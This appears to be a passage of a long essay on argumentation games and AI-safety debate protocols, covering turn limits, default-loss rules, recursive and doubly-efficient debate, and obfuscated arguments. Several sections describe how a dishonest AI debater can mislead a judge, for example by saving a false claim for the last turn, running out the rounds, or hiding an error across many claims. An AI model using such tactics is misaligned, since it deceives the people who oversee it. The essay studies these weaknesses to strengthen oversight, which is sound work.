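Governatori and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves every such problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof translates another NP-complete problem into this one. The other problem is to decide whether an agent can give up some of its intentions to meet an obligation they block, without failing any other obligation. In the translation, each intention becomes a rule that the player may reveal or withhold.

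The 2021 chapter extends the result to arguments judged by the grounded extension. A computer can quickly work out the grounded extension once it has every argument, but a player may find it very hard to decide which of its own arguments to put forward.

The formal rules assume that a player passes only if no set would work. A player with limited computing time may have to pass before checking every set, and the other side cannot tell whether this happened. A player can prove that a set wins by playing it, but a player that passes generally has no short proof that every set would have failed, unless NP = coNP, a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory. A judge who wanted to confirm that the player had no reply might have to repeat the whole search.

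NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so many disputes may be easy, especially short ones. The decision problem also covers only the current turn. A set that restores the player's claim now may give the other side what it needs for its next move, and the player cannot check for this without knowing the other side's rules.

### Uncertainty about which attacks count

Players may also know every argument but not know which attacks the judge will accept. Grossi and van der Hoek (2012), in *Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games*, study the grounded game under this kind of uncertainty. In their example, a prosecutor relies on argument *a*, that a witness saw the defendant leaving the scene of a murder. The defense can object that the witness is short-sighted (*b*), to which the prosecutor can reply that she was wearing glasses (*c*). The defense can also object that the scene was dark and the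 witness too far away (*d*). Both lawyers expect one of three judges, with the same probabilities in mind:

| Judge | Probability | Attacks the judge accepts | Is *a* justified for this judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | 10% | *d* against *a*; *c* against *b* | No |
| **Judge 2** | 50% | *b* against *a*; *c* against *b* | Yes |
| **Judge 3** | 40% | *b* against *a* | No |

If the lawyers learn which judge they have before they start, the game still gives the right result. The defense raises *d* before Judge 1 and *b* before Judge 3, and the prosecutor can win only before Judge 2. The prosecutor's chance of winning is 50 percent, the same as the probability that *a* is in the grounded extension. Grossi and van der Hoek prove that these two probabilities are always equal when the players can see which attacks apply before they argue.

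The match can fail if the lawyers have to argue without knowing which judge will decide. The defense can make only one objection. If it chooses *d*, it persuades only Judge 1, so the prosecutor wins with a probability of 90 percent. If it chooses *b*, the prosecutor replies with *c* and wins if the judge is Judge 1, who disregards *b*, or Judge 2, who accepts *c*. The defense does best with *b*, but the prosecutor still wins with a probability of 60 percent, while *a* is justified with a probability of only 50 percent. The extra 10 points come from Judge 1, who would have accepted *d*, which the defense knew about but had to leave out.

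Grossi and van der Hoek attribute the mismatch to the combination of uncertainty and the limit of one argument per move. They conjecture that letting players make several arguments in one move would restore the match. In this case it would, since a defense that raised *b* and *d* together would win before Judges 1 and 3 and bring the prosecutor back to 50 percent.

### A counterargument that only the winner knows

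More computing time or longer turns would not help a player who has no access to the decisive fact. Imagine that a seller and a buyer are arguing about whether a house has a dry cellar, and that four arguments bear on the question:

- *a*: The cellar is dry, because a surveyor found no damp.
- *b*: The surveyor came in summer, and the cellar floods every winter.
- *c*: It will not flood again, because a new drain carries the water away.
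- *d*: The drain failed its test.

Each argument after *a* attacks the one before it. The buyer knows about the flooding, but only the seller has seen the test result. The seller plays *a*, the buyer replies with *b*, and the seller answers with *c*. The buyer has no further argument and passes, so the seller wins.

With only the first three arguments, *c* has no attackers, so *b* is out and *a* is in, and the verdict fits everything the two sides have said. With *d* included, *c* is out, *b* is in and *a* is out. Governatori and colleagues use the term "omniscient framework" for one that contains all the players' arguments, including private ones, and by that standard the seller should have lost. The default-loss rule rewards the seller for hiding the test result, because the seller would have lost by disclosing it.

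The buyer might do better under rules that allow questions. In Prakken's framework, the buyer could ask why the seller thinks the drain carries the water away. The seller would then be losing until he gave a reason, even though the buyer had no counterargument. But the seller could cite the contractor's assurances without mentioning the test. And if the buyer could keep asking forever, the buyer could just as easily hold up a seller whose drain really worked.

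A judge who knew that the buyer had no access to test results should learn little from the buyer's silence about them. In the calculation from the first section, if the challenger always misses the flaw, the probability that the claim is true stays at 50 percent. The seller's win shows only that the buyer could not find an answer to *c*, not that the claim about the cellar is justified.

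## How length and turn limits change who loses

The buyer in the cellar dispute lost because the seller hid the failed test. A limit on the number of moves can produce the same wrong result even when both sides know everything. The chain ran from the surveyor's report (*a*) through the winter floods (*b*) and the new drain (*c*) to the failed test (*d*). Suppose it has two more arguments, each of which attacks the one before it:

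- *e*: The builder repaired the drain after the test.
- *f*: The repair has already cracked.

The seller plays *a*, *c* and *e*, and the buyer plays *b*, *d* and *f*. Nothing attacks *f*, so the seller has no reply and the buyer wins. This is the right result, because *f*, *d* and *b* are in the grounded extension and *a* is out. But suppose the rules allow only five moves and award the win to whoever moves last. The seller then wins by playing *e*, even though the buyer could have refuted it with *f*.

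| Limit | Last argument | Winner | Right winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 move** | *a* | Seller | No |
| **2 moves** | *b* | Buyer | Yes |
| **3 moves** | *c* | Seller | No |
| **4 moves** | *d* | Buyer | Yes |
| **5 moves** | *e* | Seller | No |
| **6 moves or more** | *f* | Buyer | Yes |

The limits of two and four moves give the right winner only by luck. If the builder had since replaced the cracked pipe, the chain would have a seventh argument and *a* would be in. The seller would then deserve to win, but the buyer would still win under either limit.

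Suppose the chain has *n* arguments, the limit is *k* moves, and the proponent makes the odd-numbered moves. If *k* is at least *n*, the proponent wins exactly when *n* is odd, which is also when the first argument is in. If *k* is less than *n*, the proponent wins exactly when *k* is odd. A limit shorter than the chain gives the wrong winner whenever one of the two numbers is odd and the other is even. If odd and even chains are equally likely, such a limit gives the wrong winner half the time.

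Much the same holds for frameworks with branches. Caminada numbers the arguments in a way that shows how long a limit has to be. An argument that is in gets one more than the highest number among its attackers, or 1 if it has none. An argument that is out gets one more than the lowest number among its attackers that are in. In the cellar dispute, *f* gets 1, *e* gets 2, and so on up to 6 for *a*.

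If the framework has no loops and both players play as well as possible, the number of the initial argument is the smallest limit from which the right player always wins. That player can finish within that many moves by always answering with the lowest-numbered attacker that is in. The other player can make the dispute last that long by choosing high-numbered attackers. With a shorter limit, whoever has the last move wins. For example, in the earlier framework *d* → *b* → *a* ← *c* ← *e* ← *f*, *a* has the number 4. With a limit of three moves, the proponent wins by answering *b* with *d* or *c* with *e*, although *a* is out.

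An organizer who could calculate this number beforehand would not need the dispute, because the calculation already shows whether the argument is in.

### How many moves a proof takes

A single win in the standard grounded game may reflect only the opponent's mistakes, so the proponent has to show its whole winning strategy to prove that an argument is in. Showing the whole strategy can take an enormous number of moves even if each line of play is short.

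Suppose *p*₁ has no attackers. Each later argument *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on has two attackers, and the *p* argument one level below attacks both. With 11 levels, the framework has 31 arguments, and no line of play takes more than 21 moves. But the opponent has two choices at each of ten levels, so the proponent's strategy has 1,024 lines and 4,093 moves. With 21 levels and 61 arguments, the strategy has more than four million moves. Most are repetitions, because the proponent has to defend the lower arguments again on every branch.

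The Grounded Discussion Game avoids the repetition by recording concessions. Once the opponent has conceded *p*₁, the concession also counts against later objections that *p*₁ attacks, so the proponent never has to defend *p*₁ twice. If the proponent always plays its lowest-numbered argument, it claims each of its arguments once and the opponent concedes each once. The opponent also raises and retracts each objection once. The total is twice the number of arguments involved, or 62 moves for the framework with 11 levels and 122 for the one with 21.

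Both games construct a strongly admissible set during play, as *Strong admissibility revisited* (Caminada and Dunne, 2019) describes. A set of arguments is strongly admissible if each member is defended by other members that themselves form a strongly admissible set, which rules out circular support. In the Nixon example, the set containing only *x* is admissible but not strongly admissible, because *x* has only itself as a defense against *y*. To show that an argument is in the grounded extension, the proponent needs only a strongly admissible set that contains it, which may be a small part of the framework. The length of the Grounded Discussion Game is proportional to the number of arguments in this set plus the number of objections they defeat, while the standard game can need exponentially many moves.

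The Grounded Discussion Game also stays short when the players choose badly. If either player uses an argument a second time in a claim or an objection, the discussion ends and the other player wins. A framework with *N* arguments therefore allows at most *N* + 1 claims and objections and *N* concessions and retractions, so a limit of 2*N* + 1 moves never cuts a discussion short.

A shorter limit can change the winner only by depriving a proponent of a win it deserved. The proponent wins only if the opponent has conceded the main argument, so moving last does not help. The seller who plays *e* as the fifth move has obtained no concessions and correctly loses. Caminada proves that, at every stage, the arguments the opponent has conceded are justified, so stopping early cannot make a false concession count. If the cellar dispute had the seventh argument, the seller would need 14 moves to win,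 seven to reach the end of the chain and seven for the opponent's concessions and retractions. With a limit of 13, the seller would lose.

### Disputes in which a player can start again

In the Grounded Discussion Game, the proponent can lose because of one bad choice. *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes* (Dunne and Bench-Capon, 2001) studies a more forgiving game that, like the preferred game, tests the credulous standard.

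A player normally has to attack the other player's latest argument. The proponent's arguments must be consistent with one another, and the opponent may not use an argument that they attack. A player who cannot attack the latest argument may still have another option:

- The opponent may go back to the most recent of the proponent's arguments that it can attack in a new way.
- The proponent may retract everything except its initial argument and start again, but it may not rebuild a set of arguments that has already failed.

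A player with no legal move loses. In one example, *y* and *z* both attack the initial argument *x*. The proponent can answer *y* with either *u* or *v*, but can answer *z* only with *w*, which conflicts with *v*. If the proponent chooses *u* and then *w*, it wins after four moves, not counting *x*. If it chooses *v*, it can't answer *z*, so it has to retract *v* and start again. It then wins after eight moves.

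Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that every completed dispute about a given argument has the same winner, however well or badly the players choose their moves. A mistake only makes the dispute longer. Under a length limit, a mistake can also change the winner. If the rules stopped the example after seven moves and declared the last player to move the winner, the proponent that chose *v* would lose, because the opponent would have moved last by playing *z*.

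The shortest successful defense takes two moves for each argument besides the initial one in the smallest admissible set containing it. In the example, this set is *x*, *u* and *w*, so the shortest defense takes four moves. But finding a short defense may be hard, because deciding whether an argument is credulously acceptable is NP-complete.

Showing that no defense exists can take far longer. One of the examples in the paper is a logical formula, which we can restate as a dinner party. The proponent claims that some plan will satisfy four guests:

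- The first guest wants music or wine.
- The second wants music or no wine.
- The third wants wine or no music.
- The fourth wants no music or no wine.

No plan satisfies all four guests. The opponent raises the first guest's demand, and the proponent promises music. The opponent raises the third guest's demand, and the proponent adds wine. The fourth guest's demand then forces the proponent to retract both promises. The proponent next tries wine without music, which violates the second guest's demand, and then music without wine, which violates the third's. When the opponent raises the first guest's demand again, the proponent has nothing left to promise. The refutation takes 15 moves, although the plan involves only two choices, whether to have music and whether to have wine.

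Dunne and Bench-Capon show that disputes over some frameworks take exponentially many moves, even if the players take the shortest route. They turn each dispute into a proof. In the dinner example, each retraction becomes a step toward proving that no plan can work. If there are *n* things to decide and *m* demands, the proof has at most 2*n* + *m* more steps than the dispute has moves, so a short dispute would yield a short proof.

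The proofs belong to a version of Gentzen's sequent calculus, a standard system of logic, that leaves out a rule called cut. Roughly, cut lets a proof establish an intermediate result once and reuse it. Some statements have short proofs with cut but only exponentially long proofs without it, so disputes about them must also be exponentially long. More powerful rules might shorten some of these disputes, but Dunne and Bench-Capon think it unlikely that any reasonable game could settle every dispute quickly. Such a game would provide short proofs that no defense exists, which is impossible unless NP = coNP.

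A limit that gives a proponent ample time to present a good plan may thus give an opponent far too little time to show that no plan exists. If the dinner dispute stopped after 12 moves, the proponent would have just promised music for the second time. Because that promise answers the last demand, the proponent would win under a rule that favors the last mover, even though every plan fails.

### Loui's case for verdicts under limited resources

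People often have to decide before they have heard every argument. In *Process and Policy*, Loui (1992) proposed formal disputes as a model of reasoning under such limits. He treats conflicting rules as policies to weigh in deliberation, and argues that disputes suit this work when resources are limited and a reasoner must search for arguments one at a time. He thinks reasoners construct rational beliefs through a process such as disputation, so he rejects the idea that logic merely constrains those beliefs from outside. He also rejects the idea that all reasons are conclusive.

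Prakken places Loui among writers who consider a decision rational if a fair and effective procedure produced it. AI researchers had developed logics that could withdraw a conclusion when new information arrived, partly to model reasoning with limited resources, but these logics themselves required a lot of computation. According to Prakken, Loui responded by putting the resource limits into the procedure instead of the logic.

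On this view, a conclusion can be warranted for now because a fair procedure reached it before time ran out. Someone who must decide today whether to buy a house cannot wait for every possible argument. Resuming the dispute with new information can overturn the conclusion.

Loui's view is somewhat persuasive when the cellar dispute stops after five moves. By then the parties have mentioned the winter floods, the drain, the failed test and the repair, and the surveyor's conclusion holds on those facts. A buyer who relies on it is better informed than one who heard only the first argument.

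If the chain was longer than five arguments, anyone who knew the turn limit could have named the winner before the dispute began. A procedure can hardly be effective if its verdict depends on the turn limit rather than the facts about the cellar. It is also not obviously fair, since the seller had three turns and the buyer two.

Loui's case is more convincing if replies become rarer as the dispute goes on. Suppose that, when time runs out, there is a probability *r* that a reply exists to the last argument, the same probability that a reply exists to that reply, and so on. The last argument then stands if the number of missing replies is even. The probability of this is

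(1 − *r*)(1 + *r*² + *r*⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + *r*).

This is the same formula as for a silent challenger in the first section, with *r* in place of the share of missed flaws. The calculation is a simplification, since players who know that time is short will choose their arguments differently. It still shows that, under a time limit, a judge can put some trust in the last word if the parties raised their best objections early and few good replies remain, but almost none if nearly every argument has an answer.

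### The last word in AI debate

Language models can nearly always produce another reply. If the judge cannot tell good replies from bad ones, an AI debate with a fixed number of rounds may behave like a very long chain of replies. In the vacation debate, Bali wins only if Bob gets one more turn to mention the expedited passport service.

If each new reply persuades the judge and neither debater knows when the debate will end, a debater with a weak position has a reason to keep replying. Conceding guarantees a loss, but making up another rebuttal gives the debater about an even chance of having the last word. If the debaters know the limit, whoever speaks last can save a false but convincing claim for the final turn, when nobody can answer it.

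An honest debater wins if every dishonest argument has a convincing rebuttal, honest arguments eventually reach a statement that has none, and the limit leaves room to reach that statement. But if every statement has a convincing rebuttal, honest and dishonest statements play the same part in the game, so no scoring rule that depends only on the judge's verdict can make honesty the uniquely best strategy. Dishonest rebuttals may still be much harder to find than honest ones, which would help honest debaters in practice, especially while models cannot yet find every possible reply.

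Recursive debate is designed to keep the last word from deciding the outcome by ending at something the judge can check. Suppose a prover states the total of 1,024 receipts, and the judge has time to look at only one. The prover gives a subtotal for each half, and the judge confirms that the two subtotals add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false too, so an honest critic who knows the true figures can choose a false one. The prover splits that subtotal in the same way. After ten rounds, the debate has reached a single receipt, and the judge settles the dispute by looking at it.

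With only six rounds, the debate stops at a subtotal for 16 receipts, which this judge cannot check. If an unchecked claim counts in the prover's favor, a false total wins even though the critic identified a false subtotal every time. If it counts against the prover, a prover with a true total loses whenever the critic keeps disputing until the rounds run out. Neither default is reliable when settling a claim takes more rounds than the debate allows.

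Longer turns can make up for fewer rounds. If the prover divides each amount into four parts instead of two, five rounds are enough, because 4⁵ is 1,024. If it divides each amount into 32 parts, two rounds are enough, but the judge has to add 32 figures in each round. Many real arguments lack this regular structure, so people may not know in advance how many rounds an argument needs.

A dishonest critic can also use up the rounds by changing which argument the debate examines. It might calculate a different total instead of disputing one of the prover's subtotals, then challenge the prover to find the error. The critic can make that calculation so long that the debate runs out of rounds before reaching the error. The rules can prevent this by requiring the critic to dispute one of the prover's subclaims. Alternatively, the debate can examine both arguments in parallel, which takes about twice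 the work, so that it still follows the prover's argument down to a receipt.

### Remedies for a limit that is too short

Debate organizers can forbid new arguments in the last turn. This stops a player from saving a new argument for the end, but gives the same advantage to whoever speaks just before. In the cellar dispute with a limit of five moves, the seller could not use *e*, so the buyer would win with *d*. If the chain had an odd number of arguments, the buyer's win would be wrong. Because every reply in such a chain is a new argument, the ban has the same effect as shortening the limit by one move.

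Equal budgets are fairer in that neither side can win merely by talking more. But if the players alternate and have the same number of turns, the opponent always speaks last. The proponent then loses every chain that the limit cuts short, including those it should have won. If both players submit their statements at the same time, neither has the advantage of speaking last, but both final statements go unanswered. Equal budgets also disadvantage a side whose task takes longer, as the opponent's does in the dinner dispute.

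A provisional verdict leaves the result open. In an example from Prakken, one party says that a contract exists because there was an offer and an acceptance. The second objects that the acceptance came late, and the first replies that it was recognized anyway. The second agrees that a late acceptance counts if it was recognized, but denies that this one was. The first party has won the exchange of arguments, but under Prakken's rule nobody wins the dispute until the second party has conceded all the premises the winning arguments depend on.

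Under this rule, the cellar dispute would have no winner after five moves if the buyer denied that the builder had repaired the drain. That is more accurate than declaring the seller the winner, but a stubborn player could avoid defeat by denying one premise. Training also requires a reward for each debater. If both received half the points for an unfinished debate, a debater that expected to lose would gain by prolonging it until time ran out.

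A provisional verdict is most useful when it shows what work remains. If the debate about the receipts stops after six rounds, the judge knows which 16 receipts are still in dispute and can add them up later.

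## AI debate protocols in which an unchallenged step stands

The debate about the 1,024 receipts follows a pattern that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In their example, the prover states how many primes there are below some huge number *x*. The debaters then halve the range repeatedly, as they did with the receipts, until one number is left. The judge only has to check the arithmetic and test whether that number is prime.

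If *x* is 2²⁰⁰, the range contains about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ numbers, but the debate takes only 200 rounds. A prover that gives true counts can defend whichever half the critic picks, so the critic cannot win.

To keep debates this short, Irving and colleagues let a debater win by refuting a single argument, whereas competitive debating customarily penalizes debaters who don't respond to all of their opponent's arguments. A critic can ignore 99 claims and win by refuting the hundredth, but if it attacks a true claim, any false claims among the others stand.

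The rules can also prevent a debater from attacking one claim after another. Suppose a debater says that a proof of several thousand pages is wrong and that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. By calling it the first mistake, the debater accepts everything before it. If the lemma does follow from the earlier results, the debater cannot then attack one of those results instead.

Irving and colleagues also describe a game in which silence counts as an admission. Two debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see. They may say anything about the photo, but each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. If one debater falsely says that a certain pixel is green, the other can reveal that pixel and win, so a debater who does not reveal it admits that the claim is true. The inference is reasonable because the silent debater can see the photo and does not have to search for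 a refutation. In informal games between people, the honest player usually won.

### What debaters with unlimited computing power could settle

To find out which questions debate could settle in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a fast computer program, *H*. It reads a question *q* and the debaters' statements and outputs whether the prover has won. Without debaters, *H* can settle only the questions it can answer by itself. If a prover may make one statement, *H* can settle any question whose answer has a proof that *H* can check quickly. With more turns, the prover should win exactly when this formula is true:

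∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

The formula means that the prover has a winning strategy. The prover can make a statement *x*₀ such that, whatever the critic replies (*x*₁), the prover can make a further statement *x*₂, and so on, until *H* accepts.

Perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE if longer questions may have longer debates, within reasonable limits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because complexity theorists had already shown that formulas of this kind can express every PSPACE problem. One such problem is whether the first player can win a game of Go with a limit on turns. The debaters can settle it by playing the game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

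The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, an honest critic has to know which half has the false count, and a critic that cannot calculate this has to guess. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps to count the primes below 2²⁰⁰, or about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps per second.

Irving and colleagues call the PSPACE result an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to reach it. The result shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle. But a real critic may leave a claim unanswered because it cannot do the calculation, so the result does not justify trusting that claim.

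### Structured debate and payments to continue

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI held debates between people to test whether the method worked in practice. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe short but tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. When the debaters could write freely, the dishonest one often evaded questions, pretended not to understand them or steered the debate away from weak points.

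Barnes and colleagues therefore wrote stricter rules. In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it:

1. Both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims.
2. Each debater may object to any part of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. If it concedes one, it adds the objection to its argument.
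4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.

The winner of the last round wins the whole debate. The rules did not specify how to choose the next subject, so the researchers let the dishonest debater choose it to make the tests harder.

Under these rules, a debater can concede an objection without losing the debate. The default-loss rule applies to arguments that nobody refutes. Barnes and colleagues explicitly assume that a debater's argument is correct if the other debater cannot show a flaw in it.

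The judge's instructions include this assumption. If the debaters concede every objection while rounds remain, the judge should assume that those objections were probably valid and that the remaining claims have no obvious objection that would have been persuasive. The judge receives no such instruction if the debate ends because it reached the maximum number of rounds. This is sensible, because a debater that has run out of rounds may still have had a good objection.

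In later rules, Barnes and Christiano let the critic object that the claims do not support the conclusion, even if each claim is true. Without this objection, the critic could have nothing to attack in a misleading argument made up of correct claims.

They also required debaters to give up a small part of their score to continue. Without this penalty, a dishonest debater could keep choosing the same question and prevent the debate from ever reaching something the judge could understand. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to take the penalty for another round. If only one is willing, it chooses the next subject. If both are, one is picked at random to choose.

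If neither debater is willing to pay for another round, the debate ends, and whoever has the better answer in that last round wins the whole debate. Refusing to pay does not by itself lose the debate, but the judge has to choose between the answers as they stand. A false answer can therefore win if it looks better to the judge and the critic does not think another round is worth paying for.

Suppose a protocol deducts 2 points from a critic for requesting another round and awards 50 for exposing a false claim. A critic that knows which claim is false gains 48 points by continuing. A critic that knows only that one of 100 claims is false has a 1 percent chance of choosing the right one, so it loses 1.5 points on average by continuing. Both critics know that the argument is wrong, but only the first has a reason to continue. Declining another round therefore shows that a debater expects to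 gain too little from it, which does not amount to accepting the other side's claim.

Barnes and Christiano also let debaters state probabilities, so they had to change how they decided the winner. Suppose the evidence justifies 98 percent confidence in a claim, and an honest debater says so, while a dishonest one claims 99.99 percent. If the win goes to whoever's probability is closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule that penalizes overconfidence. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points over the honest one when the claim is true but loses about 5.3 when it is false. On average, the honest debater scores about 0.09 points higher. A debater with doubts but no specific objection can gain by stating the right level of doubt, provided the judge can eventually decide whether the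 claim is true.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which honest debaters do not need unlimited computing power. In the simplest one, an honest debater needs only slightly more time than the task takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited time. The judge does far less work than either debater.

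The prover writes out every step of its work. The critic names a step it thinks is wrong, along with the earlier steps on which that step depends. The judge reads only those steps and checks whether the disputed step follows from the others. If it does, the prover wins. Otherwise, the critic wins.

The protocol is complete because an honest prover writes only correct steps, so it passes whichever check the critic chooses. It is sound because a wrong answer must contain at least one step that does not follow from the earlier ones. An honest critic can find that step by doing the same work itself and comparing each step.

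Many tasks also involve human judgment, and people may disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell the prover to find studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws and analyze the rest. At each point that requires judgment, the prover gives the probability that a person would say yes. For example, it might give a 75 percent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study.

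If the critic thinks this probability is wrong, it stops the debate, and the judge puts the question to human raters. The prover wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 percent. If the critic never stops the debate, the judge accepts the final result in the transcript without checking any step.

The prover must not be able to choose the outcome of an uncertain judgment. If each of 100 judgments had a 10 percent chance of going a certain way, a dishonest prover could choose that outcome every time. No single choice would look impossible, but the sequence would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Irving and colleagues left a similar problem open in 2018. In the 2023 protocol, both debaters supply random numbers, and their sum determines each outcome. If either debater chooses its number at random, the other cannot control the result.

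The honest critic lets very small errors in the probabilities pass, so an unchallenged step may be slightly wrong, and these errors could add up over a long transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a form of stability, meaning that small errors in an argument's subclaims can change its conclusion only slightly. They measure this with a number *K*. If *K* is 1, shifting every individual judgment by at most one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by less than one point.

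Under this assumption, the judge accepts a correct claim from an honest prover at least 60 percent of the time. If the claim is false and the critic is honest, the judge accepts it at most 40 percent of the time. Repeating the debate makes the verdict more reliable. If each of 101 independent debates has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the transcript, but it may still be very large. When *K* is 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million judgments of a single disputed step. A tighter proof might reduce this number, but the published guarantee is far from practical for human raters.

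During training, people answer questions about the disputed steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the debate without people after training and trusting the prover's output unless the critic points out a flaw. The only assurance that the output is correct would then be that the critic pointed out none.

### A circuit with 1,024 gates

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the number of bits a judge must read to decide correctly under the best possible protocol. One of their protocols checks the output of a circuit, a network of gates that each compute one bit from two others. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

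A small circuit has inputs 1, 1, 0 and 1. Gate 1 is an AND gate for the first two inputs, gate 2 is an OR gate for the last two, and gate 3 is an AND gate for the outputs of gates 1 and 2. All three gates should output 1. If the prover falsely claims that the circuit outputs 0, it has to write a value for every gate, and the critic can answer any set of values it writes.

| Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | The critic's answer |
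|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Gate 3 is wrong, because 1 AND 1 is 1. |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Gate 2 is wrong, because 0 OR 1 is 1. |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Gate 1 is wrong, because 1 AND 1 is 1. |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Gate 3 contradicts the prover's own claim. |

The prover can move the error from one gate to another but can't remove it.

The same protocol works for a circuit with 1,024 gates. The prover writes 1,024 values, and the critic either accepts them or points to one gate. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the critic needs 10 bits to identify a gate. The judge reads those 10 bits, the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs, which makes

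log₂(1,024) + 3 = 10 + 3 = 13 bits.

The judge reads 13 of the 1,034 bits the debaters write. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit to what the judge reads, and for a circuit with about a million gates the judge reads 23 bits.

If the prover's written output matches its claim, the critic loses whether it accepts the values or points to a correct gate. The critic therefore has nothing to lose by inventing an objection, but this does little harm because the judge can check the gate and reject the objection.

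Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a protocol in which the debaters trace one path back from the circuit's output to an input, without writing out all the values. If the prover says that an AND gate outputs 0, it must name an input to that gate that is 0. If the next gate is an OR gate, the critic must name an input that is 1. The judge reads their choices and the circuit input where the path ends. A balanced circuit with 1,024 inputs has ten levels, so the judge reads 11 bits. But if 1,024 gates form one long chain, the judge may have to read 1,025 bits, whereas writing out all the values reduces this to 13.

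The main result of the 2026 paper is that the judge needs to read very few bits to settle any problem that debate can settle. Those problems include all of PSPACE, and some beyond it if the judge may use information prepared in advance for questions of a given length. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. The prover then writes out the calculation the judge would have made to choose a winner, and the critic may point to an error in it. The judge checks one step instead of doing the whole calculation.

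For a question with a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the amount the judge must read at about 20 bits. This is close to the minimum if the answer depends on every bit of the question. Some problems need more. If the judge's calculation takes a circuit with a trillion gates, for example, the method requires 43 bits. The general result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it limits how much the judge must read but not how much computing the debaters must do.

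### What the critic's silence is worth, and what it costs

In the circuit protocol, the critic can find an error without knowing in advance where it is, by checking each gate's value against its inputs. If it checks every gate and accepts the result, the judge has good reason to believe the prover. In the calculation from the first section, such a critic misses no flaws, so its silence raises the probability that the claim is true from 50 to 100 percent. A critic that overlooks one false transcript in twenty would raise it to about 95 percent.

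The critic's miss rate may be higher against a dishonest prover, who can put the error where the critic is least likely to notice it. Tasks that depend on human judgment are also harder to check than gates. The 2023 protocols assume that both debaters can predict human answers very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do. The people who settle disputed steps may also be wrong, so an honest critic might challenge the right step and still lose.

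For this protection, the prover has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. This is easy for 1,024 gates. But an argument that splits each claim into ten, as in the first section, has ten billion claims at the bottom if it goes ten levels deep. Writing them at one per second would take more than 300 years.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that this limit is serious. They argue that if the honest debater has limited computing power, one can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. Debate can then settle only problems in the complexity class MA, rather than all those in PSPACE. MA contains problems for which a prover can write a proof of reasonable length that a fast checker, which may use random choices, can verify with high probability.

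Experts often have good reason to be confident in answers they could not justify in this way. A physicist who has solved many similar problems may recognize the right approach to a new one, but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident in an answer far more often than they can write such an argument in a reasonable time.

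In recursive debate, debaters can save work by expanding a step only when the critic challenges it. But the critic must choose which branch to challenge before anyone has written the steps below it, and the critic may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which branch contains the flaw.

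## Arguments whose flaw no debater can locate

In 2019, Barnes played both sides of a physics debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As Barnes and colleagues describe it, she was sure both jets would reach equally far if the water lost no energy, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so would squirt water further. As the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where.

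She did have her own argument, about perpetual motion, which a judge might have found simpler and more convincing. The researchers did not want to rely on this, because the judge would have had to weigh two large arguments against each other. They wanted each debate to depend on one small claim that a judge could settle even in an unfamiliar subject.

Barnes and Christiano described the general problem in December 2020. An obfuscated argument meets three conditions:

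- A small number of false steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument has so many steps that a debater is unlikely to find a false one by searching.
- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are false.

Irving and others pointed out that the best play in a debate might require too much computation. Years later, Barnes and Christiano observed that in debates between people in ordinary language, a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose.

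### Spreading one error over a thousand claims

Barnes and Christiano show how to build such an argument in formal logic. Suppose a dishonest prover wants to defend a false statement *F*. It picks an unrelated statement *A* that has a 50 percent chance of being true, and claims both *A* and "*A* implies *F*". Together, these claims imply *F*.

An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. Since *F* is false, "*A* implies *F*" is false if *A* is true. If *A* is false, the implication is true, but the prover's other claim is false. Exactly one of the two claims is false, and a critic who does not know whether *A* is true cannot tell which.

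The prover then defends each claim in the same way. Let *G* stand for "*A* implies *F*". The prover picks two more statements, *B* and *C*, each with a 50 percent chance of being true, and makes four claims:

1. *B* implies *A*.
2. (*B* implies *A*) implies *A*.
3. *C* implies *G*.
4. (*C* implies *G*) implies *G*.

Claims 1 and 2 together prove *A*, and claims 3 and 4 together prove *G*. Again, exactly one claim is false, as we can prove by considering two cases.

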